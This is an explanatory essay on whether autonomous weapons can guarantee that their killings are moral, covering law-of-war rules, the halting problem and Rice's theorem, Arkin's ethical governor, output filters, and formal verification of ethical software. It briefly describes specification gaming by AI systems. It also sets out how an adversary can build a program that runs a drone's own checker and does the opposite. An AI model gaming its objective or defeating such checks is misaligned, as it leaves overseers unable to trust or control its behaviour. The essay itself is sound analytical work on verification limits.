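# Why a machine cannot guarantee the morality of its own lethal actions

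## What would it mean for a weapon to guarantee that its killings are moral?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used a few of these weapons for decades in narrow roles, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is now widening the range of targets that software can pick out. The person who fires a rifle bears the moral burden of the shot because the rifle plays no part in choosing whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon's software does part of the choosing, so people who mean to use one need some assurance, before they activate it, that it will kill only when killing is morally right.

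There are three arguments that nobody can give that assurance in full. The first is that no one can completely verify the weapon's ethical reasoning, the second is that people disagree about the values it should follow, and the third is that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Their strength depends a good deal on the kind of assurance in question, and distinguishing the kinds requires some terms from military policy, the law of war and software engineering.

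### Levels of human involvement

Writers classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Take a sentry gun that monitors a strip of ground with a camera and aims itself with motors. If it fires only when a guard presses the trigger, it is a human-in-the-loop weapon. If it fires by itself while the guard watches a screen with a stop button, it is human-on-the-loop. If the guard switches it on and leaves it unsupervised, it is human-out-of-the-loop.

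The distinction between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, puts the sentry gun out of the loop even though a commander can turn it off, because once it is running it finds and engages targets on its own. The entry classifies the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided, fast-firing gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, the same way. A sailor may supervise Phalanx, but a missile crosses the last stretch of water in seconds, so the power to intervene is of little use because nobody can act in time.

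The American military classifies these weapons mainly by who selects the targets. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects targets itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it, so a sentry gun that does this is autonomous with or without a stop button. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. Other governments define autonomous weapons differently, which is one reason more than a decade of United Nations talks has produced no agreed definition.

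Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its operators' orders as much as on its engineering. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril's Altius drones can fly a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. Without that rule, the same drones would be autonomous weapons.

Both armies in Ukraine field drones that use AI to recognise targets and steer themselves to them, but fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield in September, according to McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. Pilots still flew most drones in June, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone whose AI chose its final target killed three civilians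 in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, as Tu.no reported in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

### The rules a weapon would have to follow

People who want to give a weapon moral standards usually start with the law of war, because states have already written it down. Three of its rules govern the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under the rule of precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances allow, and call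 off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

In a case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Suppose we add that one of them now stands against the wall of a block of flats.

Distinction requires the attacker to know that this vehicle is a working enemy tank, not a burnt-out hull or a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. Proportionality requires estimating how many residents an explosion would kill, then judging whether destroying one tank at this point in the battle is worth that many deaths, though there is no common unit for measuring the two. Precaution requires considering whether the drone could wait for the tank to move or approach from the street side. The brigade's commander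 may have settled these questions for a column in an open field, but nobody has settled them for a tank beside an occupied building. If the drone attacks anyway, its software has in effect determined that the attack meets all three requirements.

A killing can also be legal and still be immoral. An army that invades its neighbour for plunder can obey all three rules in every engagement, and many philosophers would still call its killings wrong. A weapon that always obeyed the law would meet a demanding standard, but a lower one than morality.

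### The hope of a better soldier

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) attacks the hope that engineers could make a machine morally as well as physically superior to human fighters by programming principles of conduct such as the Geneva Conventions into its controls. The hope is a serious one because the machine would be free of the rage, vengefulness, bias and inconsistency that lie behind many atrocities. A machine also has no life to protect, so its designers can set it to hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot.

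Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command made the military case for such machines bluntly in 2005, in remarks quoted in *Warfare*: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The same entry cites research in which up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. A machine would not leave such an act out of its logs to protect a comrade. These are reasonable points, and an argument against autonomous weapons misses them if it compares the weapons with an ideal soldier rather than with the real alternative, a nineteen-year-old under fire.

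The modest version of this hope is that machines would commit fewer wrongs than soldiers do. The ambitious version, which the three arguments address most directly, is that a machine programmed with the right rules would commit none.

### A guarantee is more than reliability

A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is an assurance, given before use, that a system will act rightly in every case it can meet. Reliability is a low expected rate of error. The difference is easy to write down. Let *S* be the set of situations that the weapon can meet, *A*(*s*) the action it takes in situation *s*, and *R*(*s*) the set of actions that are morally acceptable there. Then:

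- Guarantee: for every *s* in *S*, *A*(*s*) belongs to *R*(*s*).
- Reliability: when situations arise with the frequencies that the designers expect, the probability that *A*(*s*) falls outside *R*(*s*) is at most some small number *ε*.

A single situation in which the weapon would kill immorally is enough to break a guarantee, however rare that situation is. A weapon can still be reliable if such situations are expected to be rare, but that expectation is hard to rely on in war, because an enemy who discovers a situation in which the weapon fails will try to produce it again.

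The number of attacks matters too. If one attack in a thousand is wrongful and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%; in five thousand attacks it is above 99%. Russian and Ukrainian troops together launch thousands of drones a day, according to AsiaOne. If all of those drones were autonomous and had that error rate, wrongful attacks would happen daily, though that rate might still be lower than that of the soldiers the drones replaced.

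The U.S. Department of Defense asks for reliability. Its directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, where minimising means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission. It expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A weapon that never fired would never kill wrongly, but it would be useless, and holding fire is not always right. A Phalanx that let a missile through, for example, would leave the ship's crew to die. The useful question is therefore whether a weapon that does fire can guarantee that its killings are moral.

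### Verification, validation and three kinds of assurance

Software engineers distinguish between two ways of checking a system, verification and validation, but people debating weapons often confuse them. Both require a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people wanted.

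In the example of the scattered tanks, engineers might specify that a drone is to attack only vehicles whose outline and heat match a certain model of tank, inside a certain square on the map, within the next hour. Even if they verify perfectly that the drone follows this specification, it could still destroy the tank whose crew is surrendering. The fault would lie with the people who wrote the specification and forgot about surrender. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related failure called "specification gaming", in which an AI system finds an unexpected way to meet its stated objective while violating the intention behind it. An ordinary oversight in the drone's specification is enough to cause the wrongful attack, even if the drone finds no unexpected way to meet it.

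The Zaporizhzhia attack shows the same gap. According to Tu.no, Ukrainian investigators who analysed the code from unexploded drones found that the software could recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer towards them. In the July attack, the drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three people. Developers could improve such software until it never missed a propane tank without asking whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target.

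Even a validated weapon can kill immorally, because people can want the wrong thing. Engineers could verify and validate a weapon for a commander who wants to terrorise a town. A guarantee that a weapon's killings will be moral therefore needs at least three separate assurances, and each of the three arguments is directed at a different one.

The most technical assurance is that the software meets its specification. The argument against it is that nobody can fully verify a weapon's ethical reasoning. This argument draws partly on mathematics, where some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers them correctly in every case. It also draws on the practical difficulty of checking software that has learned its behaviour from examples, since no engineer wrote its rules.

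The guarantee also requires assurance that the specification is morally right. Somebody has to decide how many residents of the block of flats may be killed to destroy one tank, or at least choose a procedure for working it out, and thoughtful people disagree about the answer. It is also unclear whether anyone can state such judgements as rules at all. If nobody can, the engineers have no adequate specification to verify the software against, which undermines the technical assurance as well.

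The remaining assurance is that someone answers for the result. Unlike the others, it concerns what happens after a killing and does not indicate how often the weapon kills wrongly. Critics fear a responsibility gap, in which a wrong has occurred and someone ought to answer for it, but no one can fairly be held responsible. Accountability may not belong in a guarantee of moral behaviour, but one reason to include it is that a guarantee is a kind of promise, and a promise gives the people under the drone very little if no one answers for it.

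The full guarantee needs all three assurances, so a successful objection to any one of them defeats it. Progress on one also does nothing to establish the others. For example, a flawless proof of the software would not settle the dispute about the value of a tank, and a general's accepting all blame in advance would not make the software more accurate.

### A machine that vouches for itself

With ordinary weapons, people provide the assurance that killings are moral. Engineers test the weapon, lawyers review whether its use is legal, and a commander picks the target. The U.S. Department of Defense follows this pattern for most autonomous weapons, requiring a legal review and the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the weapon enters service.

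Some proposals would put ethics inside the weapon. Onboard software would examine each attack before the weapon made it and block any that broke the rules, as in the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. At the moment of firing, only the machine carrying out the attack would certify that the attack was right.

A weapon's certificate that its attack is moral is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a flaw in a drone's vision software makes it mistake a shepherd with a stick for a rifleman. The targeting software and the ethical check both receive the same false description, so the check approves the attack. A verdict of "permitted" therefore justifies confidence only to the extent that people have reasons from outside the machine to trust the check. An on-board ethical check may well prevent some wrongful attacks, but it is also one more piece of software that outsiders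 have to verify.

Englert and colleagues want the strongest available outside evidence. They recommend that the law oblige producers to hand over the specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Whoever runs the checker then doesn't have to rely on anything the weapon reports about itself. But they also think there are limits to what any program can establish about the behaviour of programs. Their main example is a robot that must judge whether someone else's software is malicious. They then apply the same reasoning to the robot's own code to support the suspicion that the moral behaviour of such machines may be hard to predict or verify.

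## Is there a mathematical proof that no machine can always recognise the right choice?

There is a proof for one kind of choice. Englert and colleagues describe a situation with two options, one clearly right, in which all the facts are available and chance plays no part. They prove that no program picks the right option in every such case. The right option depends on what a second program would do, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can answer every question about what programs do. The proof is sound, but it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it rules out less than it first seems to.

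### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, which it will do. This can be hard even for very short programs. For example, a program of a few lines can work through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and all whole numbers *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Nobody knew for certain that this program would run for ever until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994.

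Wiles settled whether that one program halts, but in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had shown, in essence, that no single method can settle this for all programs. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which takes the text of any program together with any input and always outputs the correct answer, "halts" or "runs for ever". We could then build the checker into a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to predict what that program does when given its own text as input. Contrary then goes into an endless loop if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if it outputs "runs for ever".

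Contrary can be given its own text as input. If the checker outputs "halts", Contrary loops for ever. If the checker outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Any real checker must therefore fail on some programs, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. Faster hardware would not help, because the argument does not depend on speed.

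If a program does halt, though, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. If it stops at step one million, the person waiting learns this at that step. But if it never stops, waiting can't show her that, because at every moment the program might still be about to stop. No general method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never halt.

Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, any yes-or-no property of what a program does (as opposed to how its text looks) is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. One such property is "never orders an attack on a civilian". A program that does order such an attack can be changed so that it must first finish some unrelated calculation. The combined program is harmless if the calculation runs for ever and harmful if it halts. A program that could always tell harmful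 programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside the theory of computation, concludes from Rice's theorem that the guarantees of automated code review, or of tools that verify "aligned" behaviour in AI, can never be total, and that anyone who treats them as total is making a false claim. This is right about a tool that must answer yes or no for every program, but too strong if it means that nobody can ever have a total guarantee about a particular program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be correct every time it answers "safe", and it will give that answer for many simple programs.

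### From the trolley problem to a robot guard

The trolley problem is a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. Englert and colleagues begin with a version in which the trolley is rolling towards children at play, and someone at the junction can switch it to a track where it would severely injure workmen. One outcome may be the lesser evil, but neither choice is absolutely right, so a machine can't be faulted for failing to find the right one.

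They then change the story so that one option is always clearly better. The trolley is now heading for an abandoned track, where it will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and the bystander can stop her only by shooting her. She is about to repent and let the trolley pass, so holding fire is right, but the bystander cannot know what she will freely choose a moment later. The next version removes the puzzle about free will by having her pull hard on the lever of a switch that has rusted solid. Shooting her is now pointless, but the bystander doesn't know about the rust. A person would do no better than a machine in any of these situations.

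The last dilemma removes these excuses. The railway installs an automatic switch, and the engineer who wrote its control software is the same villain, who seems to have reformed. She hands over the source code. A robot guard must detain her while it works out whether the software would ever, on any date or after any sequence of signals, send a train onto a track where people are working. The guard must release her and let her install the software if it is safe, but keep her in custody if it is malicious.

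There is now exactly one right choice. The code determines it, and the guard can read all of the code. Even so, no program can make the guard choose correctly every time. Englert and colleagues do not consider mistakes by an honest engineer, and they expressly make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

### Hiding an instruction in a program

The guard's question is whether a particular instruction in a program will ever run. Plenty of real software contains instructions that run only in rare circumstances. Engineers at Apple hid pictures of their team in the Macintosh SE, and the Michelangelo virus activated only on a certain date. Englert and colleagues also give a military example, in which a defence ministry orders networked weapons, finds that many components come from a single foreign company, and wants to recheck all the software in them for sabotage.

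The railway engineer makes one promise that seems to help the guard. Her software always finishes quickly: for an input of *n* bits it takes at most *c·n* + *c* steps, where *c* is some fixed number. Computer scientists call this linear time. Since no run can go on for ever, it looks as though the halting problem cannot arise. Proposition 10 of the paper is that the guard's question is undecidable all the same. The proof turns any case of the halting problem into a case of the guard's question:

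1. Take any program *B* and any input *y*. We want to know whether *B* halts on *y*.
2. Write a new program *A* with *B* and *y* stored inside it. When *A* receives an input of *n* bits, it ignores what the bits are and simulates the first *n* steps of *B* running on *y*.
3. If *B* halts within those *n* steps, *A* jumps to a marked line, which in the railway case sends a train at the workmen. Otherwise *A* stops harmlessly at a different line.
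4. Now ask whether any input at all makes *A* reach the marked line. If *B* halts after *N* steps, every input of at least *N* bits does so. If *B* never halts, no input does.

With an efficient way of counting steps, *A* runs in linear time, as the engineer promised. But a guard that could always answer the question in step 4 would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The promise doesn't help because the guard has to account for every possible input. Each run is short, but there are infinitely many inputs. If *B* halts after exactly a million steps, every input shorter than a million bits is harmless and every longer one is deadly.

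### A drone that must judge a convoy

Englert and colleagues adapt the dilemma to weapons. They imagine a future in which cars and lorries drive themselves in close convoys linked by radio. Terrorists have tampered with the control software, and whole convoys have crashed, killing hundreds of people. The army sends out autonomous drones that land on suspicious vehicles and examine the autopilot's program. A drone must use deadly force to stop the convoy if and only if the program is malicious. Proposition 10 implies that no program for the drone identifies the right choice in every case.

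The exact scope of this result matters, partly because Englert and colleagues fear that governments will use it to excuse unlawful killings. Every judging program misjudges, or never finishes judging, some autopilot program, but no single autopilot program has to defeat every judge. For a single convoy, a correct judge is trivial to write. If one program always outputs "fire" and another always outputs "hold fire", one of them is right about that convoy, though we may not know which.

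So a given drone may well be right about every convoy it meets. The proof also doesn't establish how often drones would err. In one sense, most yes-or-no problems are undecidable, because there are more such problems than programs to solve them, but this counts abstract problems rather than situations on a road. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and contrived. They add that even defining a "typical" program is surprisingly difficult, because there are infinitely many programs and the share that a checker gets right can depend on how one encodes them.

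The proof does not show that humans would judge better. A soldier reading the autopilot's code also has no known method that works for all programs, and whether human thought is free of the limits of computers is a philosophical dispute that Englert and colleagues avoid. The result applies only to choices that depend on what some program would do. That may include judging whether an enemy's autonomous drone is about to attack, but not whether a tank's crew is surrendering.

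The convoy drone also has a way out that the robot guard lacks. Either machine can simulate the suspect software on one input after another, and it will eventually find a deadly input if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. For the guard that is a disaster, because an innocent engineer stays locked up for as long as the search continues. But the drone can hold fire while it searches, and holding fire is exactly the right way to treat a clean convoy. A drone that fired only after finding a deadly input would never kill the passengers of a clean convoy, even though its search would never confirm that the convoy was clean. (A deadly input might still be the result of an honest bug, which is the possibility that Englert and colleagues set aside.)

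Given unlimited time, such a drone would also stop every malicious convoy. Its main difficulty is time, since a convoy may crash long before the search reaches the deadly input. All of the drone's failures would then be attacks it did not prevent, which are grave for the people in the convoy's path but are not wrongful killings by the drone.

### A drone that never finishes deciding

The weapon's own moral reasoning could also be the endless calculation. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, imagines a drone flying to destroy enemy aircraft at a military base. It has learned three commitments from data: to destroy military targets, aircraft first; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. Its software has already approved the strike when its sensors detect a group of civilians close to the target, apparently human shields. The software must now calculate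 whether to strike or abort. The earlier approval stands until it reaches a new answer, so if the calculation never ends, the drone strikes.

Engineers would want to know beforehand whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that only predicts this, and he argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He is right that none could work for every possible drone, but engineers may still be able to settle the question for one particular drone, just as Wiles settled it for one particular search despite Turing's theorem.

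The drones that Passamonti has in mind are also unlikely to calculate endlessly. He confines his argument to machines that learn their moral principles from data. Such machines usually run neural networks, and the most common kinds put each input through a fixed number of arithmetical steps and then stop. The calculation could continue forever only if engineers placed the network inside a loop with no limit on repetitions.

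Even then, a timer would solve the problem. Engineers can set the drone to abort if it has no new answer by the last moment at which it can still turn away. Passamonti could object that a drone whose timer runs out has not decided anything, since he holds that an agent acts morally only if it makes a fresh decision in every situation and in time. But this objection bears on whether the drone is a moral agent, and the civilians at the base are just as safe if a timer makes it turn away.

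The timer replaces one default with another, and aborting can also be wrong. If the aircraft are about to take off and bomb a city, the people in that city will suffer if the drone aborts. Passamonti contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he thinks would always make a decision, even if it was only to carry on. He offers no evidence for this, and an operator who hesitates too long would let the strike go ahead, just as a drone without the timer would.

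### Real computers are finite

A timer is one instance of a more general reply to the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no program can judge every possible AI system, but argues that engineers can avoid the difficulty by building only systems that are certain to halt. A journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), develops the idea.

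Turing's theorem concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input, it must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. In principle, then, one can determine whether it halts by watching for a repeated state. A system that is certain to halt is even easier to check. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and examine each output.

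In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A picture of 16 by 16 black or white dots has 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible pictures. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe, and a drone's camera supplies far more than 256 bits. Melo and colleagues concede that this kind of checking is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take unrealistically long. They mention a method for neural networks that needs less computation. It groups inputs into regions where the network's arithmetic takes the same simple form, then handles each region as a whole.

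They also warn that a program that always halts can run forever when it is called in a loop. A language model, for example, stops after a fixed number of steps because its operators cut it off, but an AI agent that calls the model repeatedly may go on indefinitely. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They also propose giving the system a penalty that grows with running time until no reward makes it worth continuing. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter because it works only if the system actually maximises the quantity its designers specified.

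All this helps a weapon's makers more than it helps the convoy drone. The makers can choose software that halts and is easy to check, whereas the drone has to judge software chosen by an enemy, who can reuse Turing's trick. In the method Melo and colleagues describe, the enemy puts a copy of the checker inside the program. The program runs the checker on its own text, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

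Suppose that terrorists capture a drone and find that its check always finishes within ten seconds. Their autopilot needs only enough computing power to run the same check and then act. If the verdict is "clean", the autopilot crashes the convoy. If the verdict is "malicious", the autopilot drives on normally, and the drone kills passengers who were in no danger. The army could analyse both programs on a larger computer, but the terrorists could then design an autopilot to defeat that computer's checker in the same way. A determined enemy will try to produce this worst case, even though it may be rare among programs in general.

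### A filter with a default action

Melo and colleagues also have a way to avoid checking every input in advance. The system computes its output as usual and passes it to a judge, a second program that receives the input and the output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable for that input. If the judge returns "true", the output goes through. If it returns "false", a filter substitutes a default output that the judge accepts. Write *M*(*i*) for what the system does with input *i*, *J* for the judge and *d*(*i*) for the default. Then:

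- If *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is true, the filtered system outputs *M*(*i*).
- If *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is false, it outputs *d*(*i*).

Every output of the filtered system is therefore acceptable by the judge's standard, however badly the original system behaves. Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks attacks that break the rules, has much the same design.

For the filter to make a system's behaviour moral, the judge has to assess morality correctly, and every possible input needs an acceptable default. Melo and colleagues give an easy example, in which a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat and the filter brings any number below 0 or above 1 back into that range. They acknowledge that for serious uses the main difficulty is defining the judge.

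The convoy case meets neither requirement. To know whether "fire" is acceptable, the judge would have to know whether the autopilot's software is malicious, and no program can determine that correctly in every case. There is no safe default either, since Englert and colleagues stipulate that firing is wrong if the software is clean and holding fire is wrong if it is malicious.

One can question the stipulation. If a soldier does not know whether a convoy is dangerous and cannot find out in time, many people would say that she does nothing wrong by holding fire, even if the convoy later crashes. On that view holding fire is always an acceptable default, so the filter works if the judge approves "fire" only when the search has found a deadly input. This view is harder to defend when there is more evidence of malice and more people are in danger. Setting the default means deciding whether the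 passengers or the people in the convoy's path bear the risk when the drone cannot determine if the convoy is dangerous, and that moral choice cannot be derived from the mathematics.

### Moral calculations that take too long

Even a judge that always halts may take too long to be useful. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studied how much computation moral problems require under three families of ethical theory. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, deontology judges them by rules and duties, and virtue ethics, which Stenseke connects with machine learning, starts from good character.

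Stenseke introduces the subject with a salad bar. If the taste of each ingredient did not depend on the others, a diner could walk along the bar once and take everything that tasted good. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but horrible together. To be sure of the best salad, the diner has to compare every combination, and 30 ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1, more than a billion. Checking one a second would take about 34 years.

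An attack can pose the same problem. Suppose a commander has 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to give a warning, wait for nightfall or use a smaller warhead, and the effect of each on civilians depends on the others. There are then more than a billion possible plans. A computer might be able to check a billion, but every ten additional choices multiply the number by about a thousand.

Stenseke finds difficulties of this kind in every category he analyses, including planning, working out causes, dealing with other agents that also plan, logic and learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. How much this matters depends on what "perfect" requires. He notes that the difficulties are greatest when a machine must satisfy a moral ideal optimally, and he describes a trade-off between finding the best answer and finding one in time. Part of his case rests on the conjecture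 that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm, but it seldom requires them to find the best possible plan. Intractability is therefore a stronger objection to a weapon meant to minimise suffering than to one meant to stay within certain limits, though checking a plan against those limits can also be slow.

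### Software that rewrites itself

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that making machines finite does not solve the problem for AI systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite their own software. He agrees with Melo and colleagues that an exhaustive search can, in principle, check one fixed, finite system. But he thinks a guarantee for a general AI has to hold for every finite configuration the system might come to have, and there is no upper limit on the size of those configurations.

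For this he relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language for reasoning with "every" and "some". Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all and only the statements that are true of every finite collection of objects.

The proof relies on the halting problem. We can record a program's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell, and write a statement that describes a finite grid ending in a halt. If the program halts, some finite grid fits the statement. If it never halts, no finite grid does, so the statement's denial is true of every finite collection. If another program could list every statement that is true of every finite collection, we could solve the halting problem for any program by running the two side by side. Either the program would stop or the denial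 would appear in the list, so we would always learn whether the program halts. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can produce the list.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out a guarantee for one particular weapon, which is all its makers need. A drone has a particular processor, a fixed amount of memory and a battery that runs down, so it can receive only a limited number of sensor readings before it lands.

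Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed system can be "PSPACE-hard", which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that the worst cases take an enormous amount of time. For weapons this is only a warning, because PSPACE-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case as the problems get larger. It does not settle whether one drone with one specification is hard to check, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that some specifications are not hard to check.

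Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He treats the rewriting as a rule that turns each program into the next one, and asks which programs keep their status, safe or unsafe, after that change. Given certain conditions on the rule, whether a program keeps its status depends only on what the program does, so by Rice's theorem the question is undecidable. He concludes that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and determine whether it will still be safe after its next change.

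That conclusion goes further than his theorem. The theorem also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and in his example all the difficulty comes from not knowing whether a program is safe now. A program there counts as safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the rewriting rule removes its answers to all inputs except one. Every rewritten program is therefore unsafe, so it is easy to predict that a program known to be safe now will stop being safe.

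Other rewriting rules do support him. Suppose the present version is safe and contains some unrelated calculation, and the next version will be safe only if that calculation halts. Predicting the next version's safety would then require solving the halting problem. So no method can predict the safety of every system that rewrites itself, although some such systems are easy to predict.

None of this affects a weapon whose software is frozen before the mission. A drone that cannot learn in flight and accepts no updates has no next version, and Gumbau Mezquita exempts systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. His argument does apply to a drone that keeps learning from its own battles. A drone that receives new software between missions is an intermediate case, because engineers can ground it and check the software before it flies again. However, the drone is out of service during the check,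 and an exhaustive check could take longer than the war. The makers of a frozen weapon can try to avoid exhaustive checking by writing software simple enough to reason about and supplying a machine-checked proof with it.

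## What can be proved about a weapon's ethical reasoning before it is used?

Engineers can prove that some kinds of ethical software always apply their rules correctly. Researchers have done this for a robot on a small grid and for a simulated aircraft, and with AI such proofs now take much less work. The proofs cover what the software does with the information it receives, but not whether that information is true or the rules are right.

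### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the ethical governor in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. Theirs sits between the software that chooses the weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the weapon proposes a lethal action, the governor goes through four steps:

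1. It turns sensor data and mission information into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks those statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, and others from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when to use force on a particular mission. If the attack would break a single prohibition, the governor vetoes it.
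3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it vetoes the attack even though nothing forbids it.
4. It estimates the harm to bystanders and buildings from each available weapon and release point, starting with the most effective weapon. If the harm is too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. It permits the attack if it finds an acceptable combination and vetoes it otherwise.

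The last step reduces proportionality to a small table, which rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, up to low damage at level 2, up to medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and any amount at level 5. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration. An army that wanted to use the table would have to decide how much harm to bystanders each level of necessity justifies.

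The team ran the governor in a simulator, on a drone whose ordinary software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral inside the kill zone. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and vetoes the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

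Two demonstrations show that the governor can work, but not that it always will. They also take the hardest part, identifying targets, for granted. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out that Arkin's team assumed a weapon could identify targets accurately despite the fog of war, and that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The governor never had to tell soldiers at the graveside from civilian mourners. Arkin could not tell the science writer Hyman whether the Department of Defense meant to use the design. He said researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in such a project.

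### Checking every possible run

Engineers can test a governor by running it in situations they choose, or verify it formally by proving mathematically that it meets its specification in every situation the specification covers. One method of formal verification is model checking, in which a program checks every state the software can reach for any that violates the specification.

Take a much simpler governor than Arkin's, which stores three yes-or-no statements: the target is an enemy vehicle, the target is inside the permitted zone, and a civilian is present. Researchers call such stored statements "beliefs", without implying that the machine has a mind. The governor permits fire only if it holds the first two beliefs and not the third. We want to prove that it never permits fire when it believes a civilian is present, which in logical notation is:

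- □(*B*(civilian) → ¬fire)

Here □ means "always", *B*(civilian) means "the governor believes that a civilian is present", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Three beliefs, each either held or not, allow 2³ = 8 combinations. The governor withholds permission in all four combinations that include the belief that a civilian is present, so the property holds.

Engineers have avoided the halting problem by choosing software with a finite number of states, but the size of that number makes checking difficult in practice. Each added belief doubles the number of combinations, and a realistic checker must also follow how beliefs change over time. Engineers therefore usually check a small decision-making component and simplify everything around it.

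### A robot beside a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a "consequence engine", a governor that simulates each action open to a robot and predicts who would come to harm. Winfield and other colleagues had earlier built one for small robots. One robot headed for a goal while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save them by driving into their path, because they would swerve to avoid it. It always saved a single "human". When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

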